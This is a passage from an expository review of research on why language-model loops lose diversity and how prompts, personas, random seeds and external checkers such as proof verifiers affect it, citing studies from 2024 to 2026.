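| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Phi-4 | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.15 |

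Every model was most diverse at one of the three middle temperatures, which Kong and colleagues describe as an inverted U. But the peak was at 0.5 for one model, 0.9 for two and 1.2 for another, and Phi-4 scored lower at 0.5 than at 0 or 0.9. After a correction for testing many conditions at once, only Phi-4's drop at a temperature of 2 was statistically significant.

With three runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Phi-4's default conversations had an average diversity of about 0.17, and an increase would have had to be about 0.11 to pass the corrected test. A temperature setting that raised diversity by 50% would therefore probably not have passed. The results rule out a very large benefit from temperature, but they are weak evidence that there is none.

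### Prompts, personas and mixed groups

The alternative prompts differed much more than the reworded instructions in the paraphrasing experiments. One put the agents in a shared workspace with whiteboards and casual chatter. Another allowed only subjects from before 1900 and required a new one every time. A third told the agents to treat their memories as a blacklist and differ from them in at least three respects, such as subject, setting or tone. The researchers also tried contrasting personalities, biographies of three real scholars, and a brainstorming session with an explorer, a critic and a "branch keeper" who was to stop the group from settling on one idea.

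None of these prompts increased either kind of semantic diversity by a statistically significant amount. The brainstorming roles reduced the distance from the start by 0.11 for both Phi-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna. This drop may be a side effect of the measure. The role prompts told the agents they were AI researchers looking for research directions, and a group that sticks to its assigned subject will stay near its starting point however original its ideas are.

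The blacklist prompt did better than the overall verdict suggests, increasing the distance from the start by between 0.02 and 0.09 in all four models tested with it. None of the four increases is convincing alone, but their precision-weighted average is about 0.04, with a standard error of just under 0.02. This is only a hint that an instruction to avoid repetition helps, because the best of six prompts will often look good by chance. The prompt didn't make separate conversations more different. It also contained no facts about the world, so any new subjects came from what the models had already learned.

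Groups with one GPT-4o mini, one DeepSeek-V3 and one Phi-4 stayed about as close to their starting points as groups of identical models, and their separate runs were somewhat more alike. Their final distance from the start fell between that of the DeepSeek-V3 groups and those of the other two models' groups. Kong and colleagues call the comparison between mixed and identical groups exploratory because it pools the results of all the single-model groups. Models do seem to settle in regions of their own. A simple classifier trained on short conversations could tell which of five models had written a given round 97% of the time, and it was just as accurate near round 1,000.

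Kong and colleagues also changed how a Llama model chose its words. At each step, the software took the 5 to 15 most probable tokens and penalized those that would make the message resemble recent ones. With this method, within-run diversity fell from 0.14 to 0.11 and cross-run diversity fell from 0.21 to 0.11. But the method always picks the token with the best score, so it also removed random sampling. The missing randomness could explain the fall in cross-run diversity, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the penalty.

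### Unrelated passages as noise

The experiment closest to a test of outside disturbance used only GPT-4o mini. Every 30 rounds, the researchers added passages on unrelated subjects to the agents' prompts. In the first version, which used five passages, the distance from the start rose to about 0.44 during the disturbances and fell back to about 0.20 after the passages stopped. In the revised version, which continued for the full 200 rounds, the distance outside the disturbances was again about 0.20. Average diversity over the whole conversation was 0.05 higher than without the passages, with a standard error of 0.04.

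The agents evidently returned to their old subjects, but the design made this likely. The passages appeared only in the prompt for that moment, and the software didn't save them in the agents' long-term memory. Afterward, an agent could find traces of a passage only in the group's responses to it. The agents also had no reason to use the passages, just as a person chatting about dreams would probably ignore a sentence about shipping tariffs.

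The test therefore shows that the effect of an occasional irrelevant interruption wears off, but not what would happen if agents received a steady supply of relevant material and could keep it. Kong and colleagues recommend such a supply, arguing that closed groups of models need new data and perspectives to keep producing new ideas. Their theoretical argument is reasonable, but none of their experimental conditions included a steady supply.

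### Why the conversations stay in place

Kong and colleagues first tested two explanations based on how companies train chatbots. Models marketed as uncensored stayed just as close to their starting points. So did a Llama model after the researchers altered its internal activity to weaken its tendency to agree with people. The researchers suggest instead that the conversation's history keeps it near its starting point, because the models predict each new message from text that includes the earlier ones.

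The proposed mechanism involves induction heads, components of a language model that detect earlier occurrences of the current word and make whatever followed them more likely to come next. The researchers fed their transcripts to a Llama model and examined 759 places where a word had one usual continuation and some rarer ones. The usual continuation was the model's first choice 61% of the time. Its average lead over the alternatives corresponded to odds of about 50 to 1 at T = 1, which would fall to about 7 to 1 at T = 2. This resembles the rising odds of repetition that Farid measured in GPT-2.

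Copying of this kind probably contributes to repeated phrases. It is less clear whether it also keeps a conversation on the same subject, because the researchers didn't switch off the induction heads to see whether the agents then discussed a wider range of subjects. They caution that their comparisons between conditions don't establish causes either.

They also cite the disappearance of rare words as evidence. Of the words that were rare early in a conversation, only 17% appeared in its last ten rounds, compared with 92% of the common ones. But rare words are missing from most stretches of text anyway. A word that comes up once every 50 rounds on average has an 18% chance of appearing in any given ten rounds, even if the conversation hasn't changed.

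Their test with gzip, a file-compression program, is more convincing. They measured how many bytes each window added when gzip compressed it together with the conversation so far, and later windows added relatively fewer. A conversation's own history also helped compression more than the history of another run by the same model, and this advantage grew slightly over time. The later text was more predictable from what that group had already said, even as its vocabulary kept growing.

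Removing the agents' long-term memory made separate runs of GPT-4o mini more alike, by 0.18. This is unexpected if history narrows a conversation, since less memory should then allow more variety. The likely explanation is that memory preserves chance differences between runs. One group might happen to start talking about gardens and another about music, and their memories keep them on those subjects. Without memory, each group falls back on the model's usual subjects. In this case stored randomness did keep the runs different, but only by preserving each run's choice among subjects the model had already learned.

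These results didn't require interaction between agents. When the researchers ran a single agent alone with its memory for 200 rounds, its distance from the start was not reliably different from that of a group of three in any of the four models they tested.

### Two models that fall into repetition

A simpler experiment produced much more obvious collapse. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected two base models, which continue text but have no training as chatbots. Mistral Nemo continued an initial sentence, Llama 2 continued Mistral's text, and they alternated for 25 turns each. Each model received only the other's last output. The temperature was 0.7, and each output had at most 50 tokens.

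The researchers started from 50 sentences taken from news stories, novels, encyclopedia entries, scientific papers and a chatbot. In 35 of the conversations, the models ended up repeating the same or similar text, and they usually kept doing so until the conversation ended. One conversation began with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and finished as a list of local places the speaker liked to go, from the grocery store to the auto parts store. Each added place brought more words, but every sentence made the same kind of statement.

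The other 15 conversations didn't fall into repetition, but this may only be because they ended too soon. Loops began at very different points, as they would if every turn carried the same risk of starting one. A risk of 4.7% per turn would leave 30% of conversations free of repetition after 25 turns, as in the experiment, but fewer than 1% after 100. Alternatively, some starting sentences may lead to text that never repeats. Maiti and colleagues ran each conversation for the same number of turns, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Some of the conversations that avoided repetition also failed as open-ended discussions, because they jumped to unrelated material such as code or columns of numbers.

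The two models came from different companies and were trained on different data, but they still fell into loops. Their outputs settled into much tighter repetition than the chatbots' did in Kong and colleagues' experiment. The low temperature, short outputs, lack of memory and use of base models could each have contributed, but Maiti and colleagues didn't vary any of them.

### Agents with something to do

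Three chatbots in an infinite space are a poor model of agents at work. Agents that write software together have a goal, and they get constant external feedback by running their program to see whether it fails. They usually benefit from staying on the subject.

Groups with a task can still lose variety. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied agents that generate ideas together. They attribute the loss mainly to how the agents interact, not to any shortcoming of the models, and recommend preserving independence and disagreement. This differs from Kong and colleagues' finding that a lone agent stays as close to its start as a group does. Both results could be right, since agents that read each other's proposals may abandon ideas they would have pursued separately, which can't happen when agents have no task and so make no proposals.

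Conversations between models don't always converge. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* found that meanings stayed varied while vocabulary shrank, the reverse of what Kong and colleagues found. In *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) found that committees of models given identical inputs could reach different decisions even at a temperature of zero. Assigning different roles and mixing models made the outcomes less stable, whereas in Kong and colleagues' experiment both changes tended to make separate runs more alike.

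The difference may lie in what the researchers compared. Two committees can discuss the same loan application in nearly the same words, so that their transcripts would have similar embeddings, and then vote in opposite ways. The opposite votes add no new information about the applicant, because both committees had the same file. Shimao and colleagues treat this divergence as a problem for anyone who wants a committee's decisions to be reproducible. They found that reducing the agents' memory or removing the committee's chair made the outcomes more stable.

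## When varied prompts bring in outside knowledge and when they do not

Unlike a random seed, a prompt can give a model information about the world. The prompt's contribution is hard to measure in a rewriting loop or a conversation between models, because each output also depends on earlier ones. It is easier to isolate when a model answers many prompts separately and few or none of its answers return as input. In several studies of this kind, varied prompts made a model's ideas about as diverse as people's, but the most diverse ideas often came from prompts that contained almost no outside knowledge.

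### A test by origin

A prompt's source limits what it can add. By the data processing inequality, a prompt that a model writes from its own output adds no information, however original it looks.

A prompt drawn at random from a fixed list L can add at most the information that the list's author put there and the model Z lacks, which is I(X;L|Z). If the same model wrote the list, the prompt adds no information.

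A list also runs out of new entries. A program that draws at random from 20 entries needs about 72 draws on average to draw every one at least once, and every draw after that is a repeat. Combining entries makes the repetition harder to notice but adds no new material. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten documents from 20, but the resulting prompts together contain only what is in those 20 documents.

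A prompt taken from people, documents or measurements can add knowledge of the world only if it contains something relevant that the model lacks. A Shakespeare sonnet comes from outside the loop, but a language model has almost certainly seen it in training, and the sonnet contains no information about what students want to buy. Even a new and relevant document adds nothing to the output if the model ignores it.

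### Research ideas

A model can quickly start repeating ideas even when its prompts vary. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 ideas on each of seven research topics. Each prompt contained ten papers drawn at random from a relevant pool, the titles of all earlier ideas, and a request not to repeat them. The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates, and new ideas became rarer with each batch.

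The papers in those prompts were outside documents, but the model may have seen many of them in training. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem. Their main comparison used models released in 2025 and papers first posted between January and July 2026. Each prompt gave a machine-learning topic and the titles and abstracts of eight papers. A model wrote five ideas from each set of papers, for a total of 50 per topic and method of choosing papers. Control prompts gave only the topic.

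Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without papers. With four of the five methods for choosing papers, ideas pooled from different sets of papers were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse than ideas written without papers. The fifth method, which followed chains of citations and tended to pick similar sets, made almost no difference.

A fixed set of new papers therefore made the models' output less varied while giving them information they probably lacked, whereas random draws add variety without information.

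Wang and colleagues also measured which papers the ideas depended on by removing one paper at a time and checking how much the model's probabilities for the words of the finished idea changed. In 79% of ideas, the same one or two papers had the largest effect on the motivation, core idea, approach and test plan. Part of this was due to the order in which the papers were listed. After they shuffled the papers, whichever paper came first still accounted for 22% to 35% of the measured influence, compared with the 12.5% expected if order made no difference.

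The gain in diversity disappeared with the 2026 versions of the models, mainly because those models produced more varied ideas without papers. The quality advantage from using papers grew by about 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. This is weak evidence of better ideas, because another model gave the scores and they agreed only loosely with people's ratings.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that even when models and people worked from the same inputs, the models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range of types. They also more often proposed to connect or unify existing approaches.

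### Product ideas

Giving GPT-4 an outside document did less to diversify its ideas than changing the procedure. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (*Prompting Diverse Ideas*, 2024) compared 35 ways of asking for products that college students might buy for under $50. With a basic prompt, the average cosine similarity between ideas was 0.377, where lower values mean more diversity. Telling the model to think like Steve Jobs barely helped (0.368). Adding a *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming made the ideas slightly more alike (0.387).

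Chain-of-thought prompting did best, at 0.255. The model first listed short ideas, then made them bolder and more different, and finally wrote full descriptions. Ideas from business students scored 0.243. Meincke and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 could produce about 3,700 distinct ideas with the basic prompt and 4,700 with chain-of-thought. They used the same 0.8 threshold as Si and colleagues but a different embedding and task, so 200 is not a general limit for language models.

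In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) returned to this task with GPT-4o and measured diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity.

| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
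| GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt, one session | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt, a separate session for each idea | 0.452 |

The separate sessions differed only in their random draws, and they did worst. A single session did better with the same kind of prompt, presumably because the model could see what it had already listed. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased diversity from 0.618 to 0.679. Adding sonnets made the prompts much more varied but barely increased diversity.

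The students' problems brought in outside knowledge about what students find annoying or difficult. Random personas scored slightly higher on diversity, although a description such as "a nursing student who works night shifts" contains very little information that GPT-4o lacked. A high diversity score is therefore not evidence that a prompt supplied new knowledge.

Pooling ideas from four companies' models gave a score of 0.763, not significantly different from the students' score. Each model's training is an outside source for the other three, but three of the four already scored above 0.75 alone. Personas don't always help either. When Terwiesch and colleagues reanalyzed an older collection of business ideas from GPT-4, the ideas written with random personas were more alike in all four comparisons.

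### A method that beat people

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, found prompts that produced more diverse ideas than people did. They asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness products each. To avoid counting differences in wording as diversity, they classified each idea by its health goal, the psychological need it met and the type of product, which gave 810 possible combinations.

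| Source of 990 ideas | Different combinations |
|---|---|
| People | 208 |
| GPT-4o, default | 89 |
| GPT-4o at T = 1.5 | 97 |
| GPT-4o as well-known fitness innovators | 164 |
| GPT-4o as ordinary people | 208 |
| GPT-4o as ordinary people, with chain-of-thought prompting | 264 |

The ordinary personas were a random sample from a public dataset of more than 200,000 synthetic people. They included an award-winning ink chemist and a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. These descriptions contain no facts about fitness products. Deng and colleagues call a persona a "sampling cue" that directs the model to a part of its knowledge it would otherwise rarely use. If a birdwatcher persona leads to a hiking app that follows bird migration, the information about migration was already in the model.

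The chain-of-thought instructions contained no product knowledge either. The gain over people therefore came almost entirely from drawing out knowledge already in GPT-4o. This is useful to someone looking for a product, who may never have thought of the app, but it gives the model no new information.

Personas made the first ideas more varied across sessions. In samples of ten sessions, the first ideas covered an average of 6.0 combinations with the default prompt and 9.5 with ordinary personas, compared with 9.0 for ten people. But the persona stayed in the prompt throughout each session and made later ideas more repetitive. Chain-of-thought prompting offset this by making the model revise its list before adding details.

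The result also held for newer models. By default, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol covered 63 and 68 combinations, fewer than GPT-4o. With both methods, they covered 274 and 263. The study leaves open how diversity relates to the feasibility and usefulness of the ideas.

A model can also write its own cues. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) asked three models for stories, slogans and unusual uses of everyday objects. In one condition, the model first proposed five broad directions, and the researchers divided 150 requests equally among them. The resulting pools of responses were among the most diverse in the study. Asking for a response that would stand out from other likely responses also increased the average distance between outputs, by 0.04 to 0.06, and improved automatic measures of quality. Neither method used outside material.

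Prompts can have a much larger effect than repeated sampling even when they bring in no outside knowledge. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed 36% of the variation in originality to prompts, 41% to the choice of model and 11% to repeated sampling. But for fluency, meaning the number of ideas, prompts accounted for 4% of the variation and repeated sampling for 34%.

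### Synthetic car searches

Prompts that make text more varied or realistic can also make it wrong. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, studied this with Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace. They wanted to train a parser that converts a typed request such as "diesel estate under £8,000" into settings for the site's 47 search fields.

The researchers took the settings of real searches and had six language models write queries to match them. The models wrote 118,098 queries, divided equally among nine families of prompts. Each model used the same searches for all nine families, so the researchers could compare the prompts directly. They trained small parsers to recover the settings from the queries.

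The plain prompt asked only for a faithful query. Seven other families used the following additions, alone or in combination:

- Personality prompts set five standard personality traits at random to high, neutral or low.
- Adjective prompts suggested words such as "reliable" or "sleek", because shoppers in tests had used vague words that matched no search field.
- Syntax prompts asked for one of six phrasing patterns, such as a bare noun phrase or a question, in proportions taken from a study of Yahoo search logs.

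The ninth family of prompts described a person using data about a British postcode area. Under the test of origin, the syntax and postcode prompts contained measurements of the world, while the personality settings were random choices from a standard list.

The researchers compared the synthetic queries with 1,214 that recruited people had written and 15,304 that visitors had typed into the live site. They measured distance from the live queries by fitting a probability distribution to each set of embeddings and calculating how far apart the two distributions were. They tested the parsers on the recruited people's queries and scored them by F1, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when a parser finds more of the right settings and adds fewer wrong ones.

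| Prompt family | Distance from live queries | Parser score | Share of hardest queries judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 902 | 76.0 | 32% |
| Syntax | 842 | 76.9 | 38% |
| Adjectives | 945 | 77.7 | 33% |
| Personality | 927 | 78.0 | 28% |
| Postcode data | 894 | 79.2 | 37% |
| Personality, adjectives and syntax | 813 | 79.6 | 42% |

Adding syntax patterns moved the queries closer to live traffic in all four comparisons, whichever other additions were present. These prompts brought in knowledge of how people phrase searches. They also increased lexical diversity the most but improved the parser the least.

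Personality prompts improved the parser by 1.1 to 2.1 points in all four comparisons, although on their own they made the queries less like live traffic. Ventirozos and colleagues compare their effect to paraphrasing, since they gave the parser more wordings of the same search.

Some of the improvement may come from the choice of test queries. Personality prompts made the synthetic queries longer and put more of them in the first person. Most of the test queries had the same style, because 87% came from people responding to a written scenario. There were still gains on the 156 queries that people wrote without a scenario. But the researchers didn't score the parsers on live queries, which had a median length of three words, so the benefit for actual visitors is unknown.

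To look for errors, the researchers examined 927 queries that every parser had failed to read perfectly, about a tenth of a test set. A panel of three language models judged 37% of them unfaithful to the original search. That rate applies only to these queries, not to the whole dataset. The panel was also too strict, since a researcher who checked 100 of the queries by hand found only 25 unfaithful.

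Missing conditions were the most common problem, followed by invented ones. Some queries reversed a condition, so that a minimum price of £500 became "under £500". One model copied details from the postcode descriptions into its queries, turning a search for a Volvo that specified no price or location into a request for the cheapest one within 30 miles of Doncaster. The description came from real data about the area but was unrelated to the search.

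The syntax prompts probably caused errors by removing small words such as "under" and "from". Most live queries don't need these words, because people often type just a make or model. The synthetic queries had to express about six conditions on average, and some were lost without the small words. A rephrased query is as informative about the search as the plain version unless it loses a condition, and that loss acts like the noise in the witness's report.

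### Detail and spread in personas

Ventirozos and colleagues did not include a control prompt of equal length without a persona, so some of the effect may come from the added text. They cite *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) as a reason for caution. That experiment used 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 detailed personas, such as a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers. Shortened versions of the personas kept only the first few words, such as "a PR manager". Some prompts also set a word limit based on the length of a human answer.

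The score below measures lexical diversity by how rarely words and word sequences repeat.

| Model | No persona | Short persona | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.15 | 3.23 | 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3, word limit | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.87 | 2.85 | 2.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, word limit | 3.08 | 3.09 | 3.08 |

The additional detail made almost no difference, and a word limit alone did more than a detailed persona. But the limit applied to the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer prompt without a persona would work as well. Kambhatla and colleagues also compared two sets of instructions that models wrote from personas with two sets that people wrote. Both model-written sets were less diverse than both human sets on all five measures.

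In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) covered more of the range of human answers by making personas more varied. A search program repeatedly rewrote the code that generates the personas and kept versions whose personas gave more varied answers to questionnaires. The researchers then gave 100 personas from the best version a personality test that the search had not used, and compared their answers with those of 1,000 real people. The personas covered 62.9% of the range of human answers, versus 51.5% for personas based on US demographic statistics and 28.1% for personas consisting only of a name.

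These findings are compatible, because Kambhatla and colleagues made each persona longer while Paglieri and colleagues made the personas more different from one another. The demographic personas contained more outside knowledge but covered less of the human range. One likely reason is that statistics on age, work and place contain little information about personality, so the model filled the gap with its usual agreeable answers. Varying the personas more counteracted this tendency. But the researchers needed the 1,000 real answers to measure how much of the human range the personas still missed, because the search program could not measure it.

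## When random variation plus a test produces something new

The search for more varied personas kept a version of its program only if the resulting personas did well on questionnaires. This is generate-and-test, in which random variation supplies candidates and a test selects among them. It is the best case for randomness in a generative loop because random variation and a test together can find things that neither would find alone.

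### Generating and testing

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a hard question in one draw out of 1,000. The chance that 1,000 independent draws include at least one right answer is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

If each draw has a 0.1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 5,000 draws is right is over 99%. But someone who can't recognize the right answer and picks an output at random will still be right only 0.1% of the time. A perfect test doesn't help without variation either, because greedy decoding would produce the same wrong answer every time. Li and colleagues describe this as a division of labor, in which random draws explore and an external signal selects.

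The test has to be very accurate when right answers are rare. Suppose one draw in 1,000 is right, and the test accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Then 1,000 draws yield on average one right answer and about ten wrong ones that pass, so an accepted answer is right only 9% of the time. Drawing more doesn't change that, but a second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the figure to 91%. The test must also depend on something other than the model's own judgment, because a model that learned the wrong opening year for a bridge will probably accept that year when asked to check it.

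Candidates don't have to be random. Trying all 1,000 combinations of a lock in order is certain to open it, while 1,000 random attempts, with repeats allowed, succeed 63% of the time. Random draws are useful when there are too many possibilities to list and the model makes good ones much more likely than blind guessing would. If the model gives the right answer only once in a billion draws, 1,000 draws have a one in a million chance of including it.

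### How much a selection conveys

According to *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, a person who picks the best of 1,024 outputs from an old model conveys at most 10 bits through that choice. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the outputs, since log₂ 1,024 = 10. The limit doesn't depend on the outputs' length. The random draws behind a long essay may have hundreds of bits of entropy, but choosing that essay from 1,024 still conveys at most 10 bits.

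Specifying one of 1,024 outputs takes 10 bits, but the output that the software keeps often conveys less than that about the test. If the test accepts half of the outputs and the software keeps one of those at random, the result carries 1 bit about the test. The other 9 bits record which acceptable output the software kept.

When one answer in 1,000 is right, the test's verdict on each answer provides only about 0.011 bits of information, because it is almost always "wrong". A thousand verdicts provide about 11 bits at most. When half the answers are right, each verdict can provide a full bit, so a loop can gain the most information per test from problems that the model solves about half the time.

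### Where the information enters

In rejection sampling, a model answers each question several times, a test discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. Li and colleagues write the probabilities in the training data as

new probability of y ∝ (model's probability of y) × a(y)

where a(y) is 1 if output y passes the test and 0 if it fails. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 95% of the time, solves the problem by one method 4% of the time, and solves it by another method 1% of the time. In the filtered data, the two methods make up 80% and 20%. The test supplied the information that removed the wrong answer, but the preference of 4 to 1 between the two methods is the model's own. Over many rounds, a loop of this kind can still lose the rarer method by chance, as in genetic drift, even though every answer it trains on is correct.

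Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards also uses the failures. A checker gives each output a reward r, and training changes the output's probability according to r − b, where b is a baseline. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If b is the average reward, 0.25, each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, r − b is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the attempts have to differ for the checker to have any effect.

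More variation can make results worse, even with a reliable checker. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) added random noise to a model's weights during this kind of training. More noise generally raised the share of moderately difficult mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in many attempts, but it tended to worsen results on harder competition problems.

Evolutionary program search repeats the selection many times. A model proposes changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Li and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems, as examples of discovery loops that have produced certified improvements to algorithms.

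A search can need far fewer attempts when it builds on earlier successes. Suppose a good program needs ten improvements, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a given attempt. The chance of getting all ten at once is 1 in 10²⁰. If the search finds and keeps one improvement at a time, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average. Selecting each improvement takes about 6.6 bits of information, so selecting all ten takes about 66 bits. This works only if the test can detect partial progress. If it can detect only the finished program, the chance of success stays at 1 in 10²⁰ per attempt.

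The new information in such a search comes from the scores. Some scores, such as the time a program takes on a particular chip, are measurements of the world. Others, such as a check that an algorithm meets a mathematical guarantee, follow from definitions the loop may already have.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It can reliably correct a real model, because the model makes mistakes and can't work out everything that follows from the axioms. The checker can do this even though it doesn't observe the world and its verdicts already follow from the rules.

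The largest examples so far are two formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, the cubes of two positive whole numbers never add up to the cube of a third, and the same holds for every higher power. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. They proved about 30,300 theorems and used about 29,500 of them in the final proof.

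Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* (2026), shows that people wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem, so the agents had to write the intermediate statements. Lean, the checker, can reject a faulty proof, but it doesn't flag a false statement before agents waste time trying to prove it. Other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma based on a general argument, and another found a counterexample by computing a case.

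Lean's error messages also contained more information than a pass or a fail. When one file failed with "Ambiguous term" errors, an agent worked out that two different things in Lean's mathematics library shared the name Gamma.

The software that coordinated the agents checked each proof separately, treating the statements that proof relied on as true. After it marked the final theorem as proved, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single project. A separate tool confirmed that the final theorem was the intended one, and an independently written checker accepted the whole proof.

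*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run in November with 1,000 agents. The agents had no internet access, and no researcher directed them. They started with 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from the first proof. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first.

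An agent put the chance of finishing one part of the argument, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, below 1%. According to a report on the Russian site iXBT, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), about 750 agents split this part into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep. Lean could check small pieces as the agents finished them, so the team could keep partial progress, as in the ten-step program search.

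The two runs are strong evidence that a loop can be productive without observing the world, as long as a checker corrects it. They are weak evidence about the role of randomness, because the agents planned their work, took on different subtasks and read one another's notes, and Anthropic didn't compare different amounts of random sampling.

How new the result is depends on what one counts as new. Anthropic says the new part is the verification, since Wiles had already found the mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*, 2026).

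The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is new mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians verified with several checkers. Most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, but nobody had been able to derive it from the axioms, so here too the gain was in computation.

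### Random prefixes

Ordinary sampling adds randomness as the model picks each word. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead put it at the start of the input, and tested this on four small tasks:

- Sibling discovery uses a network of parents and children. The model must name two children and then the parent they share.
- Triangle discovery uses another network, in which the model must name three points that are all linked to one another.
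- Circle construction asks for a jumbled list of links that would form a closed circle if put in order.
- Line construction is the same, except that the links form an open line.

In the two discovery tasks, the model isn't given the network and has to recall it from training. All four tasks require planning. In sibling discovery, for example, the model names the parent last but has to choose it before naming the first child. Nagarajan and colleagues compare this to a pun, whose author needs the punchline before writing the setup.

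They score a model by how many different outputs are both valid and absent from the training data:

score = (number of different valid outputs not in the training data) / (total number of outputs)

Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 20 break the rules and 50 copy training examples. If 10 of the remaining 30 are repeats, the score is 20%. A triangle counts as a repeat even if its corners appear in a new order. Two circles count as the same if only their labels differ and their links are jumbled in the same way.

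Their method, seed-conditioning, puts an unrelated string of random characters before each training example. After training, the researchers prompt the model with new random strings, and each string can lead to a different output.

Even with greedy decoding, models trained this way produced varied outputs that were valid and original. Their scores were similar to those from temperature sampling in some settings and higher in others. Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, scored close to zero with temperature sampling alone because it kept producing the same few outputs. Longer random strings gave higher scores.

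The strings made outputs more diverse but didn't reduce copying from the training data. Training Gemma to predict several tokens at once did reduce copying, and it raised the model's score nearly fivefold on the discovery tasks.

For a small GPT-2 model, random strings beat temperature on the discovery tasks only when the software limited each choice to the 50 most probable tokens. This weakens the comparison, because the limit also restricts how much variety temperature can add. Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why meaningless strings help. They suggest that a string may let the model commit to one plan at the start instead of keeping many plans open at every word. They also don't know whether the method would work on realistic data.

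The outputs are new in a narrow sense. Suppose one training example shows that Anna and Ben are children of Carol, and another shows that Ben and Dina are. The combination "Anna, Dina, Carol" may be absent from the training data, but it follows from those two examples. The random string only affects which of many such combinations the model writes. It adds no information about the network, although the result may still be useful to someone who hasn't worked it out. Nagarajan and colleagues call this "in-distribution" novelty and say that it is far simpler than the novelty people want in practice.

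The validity test was also part of the scoring, not the generation, so another model trained on the unfiltered outputs would learn from the invalid combinations as well as the valid ones.

### Dice and lists of options

Several later methods also put randomness into the input. In *Learning Diverse Responses with Prefix-Conditioned Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on different responses to the same question, each paired with a different prefix. Performance rose by 5.3% on average and diversity by 198.3%.

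Random input can make a model's output more varied without special training. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) made answers to open-ended questions more diverse by using random strings through prompting alone. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) appended random embeddings to the input of unmodified models. In *Moir* (2026), a chatbot given no prompt opened with the same marker for the chatbot's turn in more than 52% of runs. After the researchers put one random token first, the most common opening token appeared in only 0.66% of runs. The random token carried no useful information, so the variety must have come from what was already in the model.

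*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of these follow-ups, randomizes the choice of ideas instead of words. To write a story, a model first names the decisions it has to make, such as the setting and the main character. For each decision, it lists several options, and a random number generator picks one. Later options depend on earlier picks, so if the setting is ancient Rome, the next options might be gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate.

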